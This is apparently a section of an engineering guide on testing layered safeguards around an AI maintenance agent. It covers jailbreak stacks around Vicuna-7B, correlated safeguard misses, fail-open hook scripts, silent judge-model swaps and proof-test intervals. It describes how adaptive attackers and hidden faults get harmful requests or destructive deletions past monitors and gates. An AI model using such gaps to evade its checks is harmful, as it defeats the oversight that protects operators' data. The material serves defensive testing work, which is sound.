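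For attacks, a more useful measure is how much effort an opponent needs to find such a command. The testers, who can be people or programs, should know the gate's rules, see every refusal and adapt. To simulate an agent with a goal of its own, the company can instruct a capable model to get a decoy database deleted despite the safeguards. The test should use a copy of the production setup, with the same layers in the same order. If no tester succeeds, the company should record the number of attempts, because a more persistent or inventive opponent might still get through.

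### Seven safeguards around a chat model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, against opponents of this kind. The stack consisted of a guard model that classifies requests and replies, two filters that examine the wording of a request, two probes of the model's internal activity, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a program that tries several altered copies of the request and follows the majority. Automated opponents tried to obtain harmful replies to 100 requests, in three separate runs.

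Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things that are easy to confuse: whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past different safeguards, whether the safeguards miss the same inputs, and how much gets through the whole stack.

To measure the safeguards' overlap on harmful requests, they let the attacker tailor its attempts to each safeguard. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. When they ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, the correlation between two runs averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, so the correlations between safeguards are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

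Most of the association came from differences in difficulty, since some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is used. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. With Llama 2, a more cautious chat model, it fell by only 34%. The safeguards clearly did not fail independently, but their joint failures could not be traced in this experiment to anything that particular pairs shared. A company that finds two checks failing against the same attacks should therefore repeat the attacks with both checks removed before concluding that the checks share a flaw.

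The control runs also need separate random choices. In an earlier version of the study, attacks on two safeguards could repeat the same search, which made the safeguards look more alike than they were. The revised version corrects this.

The formula for joint misses requires knowing whether two safeguards miss the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. One filter and one probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked anything. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts.

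A layer can also block many attempts without preventing much harm. One probe used with Llama 2 blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly changed how many succeeded, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The same could happen with the maintenance agent if a gate mostly refuses deletions that the agent's account has no permission to make. The company should run the same test with and without the gate, and credit the gate only for blocking deletions that would otherwise have gone through.

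### What gets through the whole stack

The table compares the assembled stack's results with predictions from tests of the individual safeguards. The harmful requests predicted to get through are those that got past every safeguard when the opponent attacked each one separately. The harmless requests predicted to be refused are those that at least one safeguard refused on its own.

| | Predicted | Measured |
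|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, all seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Harmful requests answered, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| Harmful requests answered, the same six around Llama 2 | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

With all seven safeguards, too few attacks succeeded to tell whether the measured success rate differed from the predicted rate. Without the guard model, the other six let through significantly more attacks than predicted, though still somewhat fewer than the best of them alone, which let through 65%. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed tested four different pairs of safeguards, no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

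They attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards. For harmful requests, though, chance in the attacks could explain much of it. With no safeguard, the opponent succeeded on 74% of requests. Given a correlation of 0.620 between runs, the share of requests on which it would succeed in both of two runs is

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

or 67%, even though nothing was there to stop it. For three pairs of safeguards that hardly reduced the attack's success, the predictions were 65% to 67% and the measured rates 72% to 76%. Combining separate tests in this way therefore credits the stack with the opponent's bad luck. A company would make the same mistake if one team failed to get past the gate on Monday, another failed to get past the judge on Tuesday, and it counted both failures as evidence for the stack.

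Interactions between safeguards better explain the refusals of harmless requests, since no opponent was searching for a way through. The assembled stack refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused alone, while Vicuna without safeguards refused 8%. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads or how the program chooses its answer, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. With Llama 2, the seven safeguards blocked all 300 harmful attempts but also refused all 500 harmless requests. A company should therefore test the complete stack with ordinary tasks as well as attacks, because people tend to switch off safeguards that keep stopping their work.

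The choice of opponent affected the results as much as the choice of safeguards. Against one automated opponent, the guard model reduced successful attacks from 74% to 3%. A second opponent, using about one-thirtieth of the search effort, did worse against each of the other six safeguards but got past the guard model 19% of the time. A company that had tested with only the more thorough opponent would have kept the guard model as its best safeguard and estimated its failure probability at less than a sixth of the rate the second opponent achieved.

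These percentages are unsuitable for calculations about an agent. Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. The tests covered single chat messages with no tool calls, and the stack had no restricted credential or backup. The reasons for testing the whole stack still apply to agents, whose layers have at least as many opportunities to interact. For example, if the gate refuses an action, the agent may try another route, which the judge then has to assess without knowing about the refusal.

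### Faults that stay hidden

A stack of protection layers can pass every test and stop working the following week. Process engineers look for hidden faults with proof tests, periodic checks that a layer would still act when needed. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the probability of an undetected dangerous fault increases with time until somebody finds and repairs it. The failure probability in a risk calculation is therefore an average over the interval between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* describes it as the average share of that interval during which the system cannot respond.

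Suppose dangerous faults occur λ times a year and the company tests every τ years. A fault is about equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval:

average unavailability ≈ λ × τ / 2

The approximation works well when a fault is unlikely within any one interval. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use the same expression and also account for the time the system is out of service for testing and repair, and for defects that the test does not exercise.

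Software checks can easily fail in this way. OpenAI's Guardrails library adds safety checks to an application. According to its *Quickstart*, if a check cannot run, for instance because its settings name an invalid model, by default it reports that it found no problem and the application continues. The documentation calls this "fail-safe" mode, although a process engineer would reserve that term for a fault that leaves the plant in a safe state. A strict mode raises an error instead.

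Claude Code has had a similar default. Companies can add a script to check each tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2025, the script blocks a call by exiting with code 2, while other error codes let the call continue. A Python script that crashes normally exits with code 1, so a bug in the script could let every call through. Newer versions have a setting that blocks the call if the script fails.

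### A gate that stops checking

Suppose the maintenance agent's gate depends on a query that counts recent writes, and the query breaks about once a year because of an expired password or a renamed table. A programmer has set the gate to allow calls when the query fails, and nothing else reveals the fault. If the company tests the gate once a month, its average unavailability is

1 × (1/12) / 2 = 0.042

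so the gate is not checking anything for about one demand in 24. The company's target allows the gate to fail on no more than one in 100 of the deletions that get past the judge, even with credit for the approver. This one fault uses up four times that allowance before anyone considers the quality of the gate's rules.

The table shows the effect of testing more often. It uses Yang's figures for the gate and one judge. Together they missed 1.3% of dangerous actions, compared with 10.5% for the judge alone.

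| Interval between tests | Share of time the gate is not checking | Dangerous deletions that get past gate and judge |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.37 | 4.7% |
| One month | 0.042 | 1.7% |
| One week | 0.0096 | 1.4% |
| One day | 0.0014 | 1.3% |

The approximation would give 0.5 for a yearly test, so that row uses the exact average. If the approver gets no credit, the gate must fail on no more than one in 1,000 of the deletions that the judge misses, and even daily testing is not frequent enough to meet that limit.

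A fault in a shared component is worse. If the function that passes commands to the gate, the judge and the approver silently stopped working once a year and the company tested it monthly, only the restricted credential and the separate backup would remain during the outage. The expected losses from this fault alone would be

10 × 0.042 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0004 per year

which is about six times the 0.000065 calculated for the whole stack with separate administrators.

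### What a test has to reveal

These figures assume that the test reveals every hidden fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls that assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because deliberately upsetting a running process is often impractical or dangerous. HSE also notes that some components cannot be tested without destroying them, and that a test may not reveal that one of several redundant channels has failed.

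Suppose a daily test reveals nine-tenths of the gate's faults, while the rest stay hidden until a full test once a year. With one fault a year in total, the average unavailability is

0.9 × (1/365) / 2 + 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.051

which is worse than a complete test once a month. The gate's daily test might be an attempt to delete a decoy database, which reveals a gate that has stopped working altogether. It would not reveal that somebody had removed the rule for the cloud provider's commands. The company should therefore vary the commands and cover every route to a deletion.

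The test also has to check each layer separately. If the judge blocks the decoy deletion, the test appears to succeed even if the gate behind it has stopped working. The company can detect this failure by running the decoy command through every check and recording each result. To test the backup, the company has to restore the data on a separate machine and confirm that it is complete and recent.

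Software can often reveal a fault immediately, which is an advantage over a relief valve. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested defences against false information planted in an agent's memory. The earlier code treated a failed call to a defence as a verdict of "benign" or "trust", so a defence could stop working without anyone noticing. The new code stops the run when a call fails and confirms that each defence gave exactly one verdict on every item it had to check. The company can likewise compare the number of tool calls with the number of gate verdicts every few minutes. It should also set the gate to block calls when its query fails, so that the failure causes an interruption somebody will report instead of going unnoticed.

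Somebody must also check that the tests take place. Bridges and Casarez give a relief valve in clean service a failure probability of 0.01 only if the plant inspects and tests it at least every four years. They begin their audits with several dozen causes and safeguards from a plant's risk studies, then look for evidence that staff inspect and maintain each one. An auditor could likewise ask for the latest test behind each failure probability in the company's calculation.

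### Model updates

A change can invalidate a test result even if nothing has broken. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Sonnet 5 also flagged only 4 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 76 for Sonnet 4.6. A company that switched to the newer version might see fewer interruptions and conclude that its judge had improved. The versions may not account for the whole difference, because Yang tested them under slightly different conditions, and an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had only 6 false alarms. That possibility is also a reason to retest after changing a judge's prompt or how the program sends it cases.

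The judge model's version can change without any action by the company. Yang sent 112 batches of actions to a judge, requesting Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 12 cases the change followed a refusal, and in 2 others the transcript showed it. In the remaining 36, only the model name recorded with each call showed the change. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection about cloud accounts and other unfamiliar areas, compared with 32% in the collection on which the gate's developers had tuned its rules. Yang draws no conclusion about the reason. If a deployed judge changed versions as unevenly, a test on routine commands would be weak evidence about the version that judges unusual ones.

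Yang had planned to discard the answers from the less common version, but that would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions with verdicts from every check. The judges overlapped whichever version answered, so changing the version seems more likely to alter a judge's miss rate than to make it independent of the other judges.

Requesting a model by a general name gives even less control. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" for another set of tests, and a model called deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 calls. The company should request a dated version where the supplier offers one, record which model answers each call, and block the tool call if that model is not on its list of tested versions. Bhowmik added a similar check after discovering that two defences had run on the wrong model. No call had failed, and every result had looked plausible. The change of model caused about two-thirds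 of the accuracy loss that the earlier study had attributed to one defence.

A model may still change without its recorded name changing. When Bhowmik reran old code on the same conversation, using a hosted model with no fixed version, the code stored 225 memories instead of 282. The company therefore also needs to send a small set of recorded cases to the judge every day. A sudden change in the answers is a reason to repeat the full test, even if the model's name is the same.

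### Edited rules and wider permissions

Adding rules to a gate can weaken it in places. When Yang added a set of cloud rules, the gate caught two more dangerous actions in one collection but only escalated another that it had previously blocked. The company can catch such changes by replaying its recorded dangerous commands before and after every edit and examining each verdict that differs. It also needs to test the edited gate on commands that the judge misses.

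Adding a safeguard is also a change that calls for retesting. When Bhowmik combined four defences, one that had worked on its own failed on every question, because it was built to access the agent's memory directly and another defence now stood between them. The failure was visible because the defence crashed. If it had instead let everything through, the combined defences would have appeared to work.

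Temporary permissions are easy to overlook because nobody regards them as part of the design. Suppose an engineer gives the maintenance agent the right to delete production databases during a migration. The restricted credential no longer protects the data, so the expected rate of losses becomes

10 × 0.013 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.003 per year

or about one loss in 300 years instead of one in 15,000. If the engineer removes the permission after a week, that one week still roughly doubles the risk for the year. A permission that expires automatically limits the damage from forgetting, provided that the agent cannot renew it.

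### What to retest after a change

The table lists the work to redo after each change. After any of the changes in the first six rows, the company should also retest the assembled stack with both attacks and ordinary tasks.

| Change | Earlier steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the agent's model | Count dangerous attempts again, then test the judge and the gate on the attempts that remain |
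| New version of the judge, or a change to its prompt or evidence | Measure its misses and false alarms, then its joint misses with the gate |
| Edited gate rule or list | Verify the gate again, replay recorded commands, and test it on cases the judge misses |
| New tool, credential or permission | Define the new accidents it makes possible, then screen every safeguard against them |
| New safeguard, or a different order of safeguards | Trace what the layers share and measure joint misses |
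| New shared service, data source or administrator | Trace shared causes again and recalculate the risk with a fault tree |
| More work for the agent, or a new kind of task | Update the demand frequency and collect test cases that resemble the new work |
| New approvers, approval page or volume of requests | Repeat the drills |
| Changed backup or deletion delay | Restore the data and try to cancel a deletion |
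| Accident, near miss or newly discovered attack | Look for missing causes, then let testers adapt the attack to the current stack |
| No known change | Continue the proof tests and the daily set of recorded cases |

The company should give the changed layer no credit in the calculation until it has finished the retest. If the remaining layers do not meet the target, it can keep the old version running or remove the agent's permission to delete anything.
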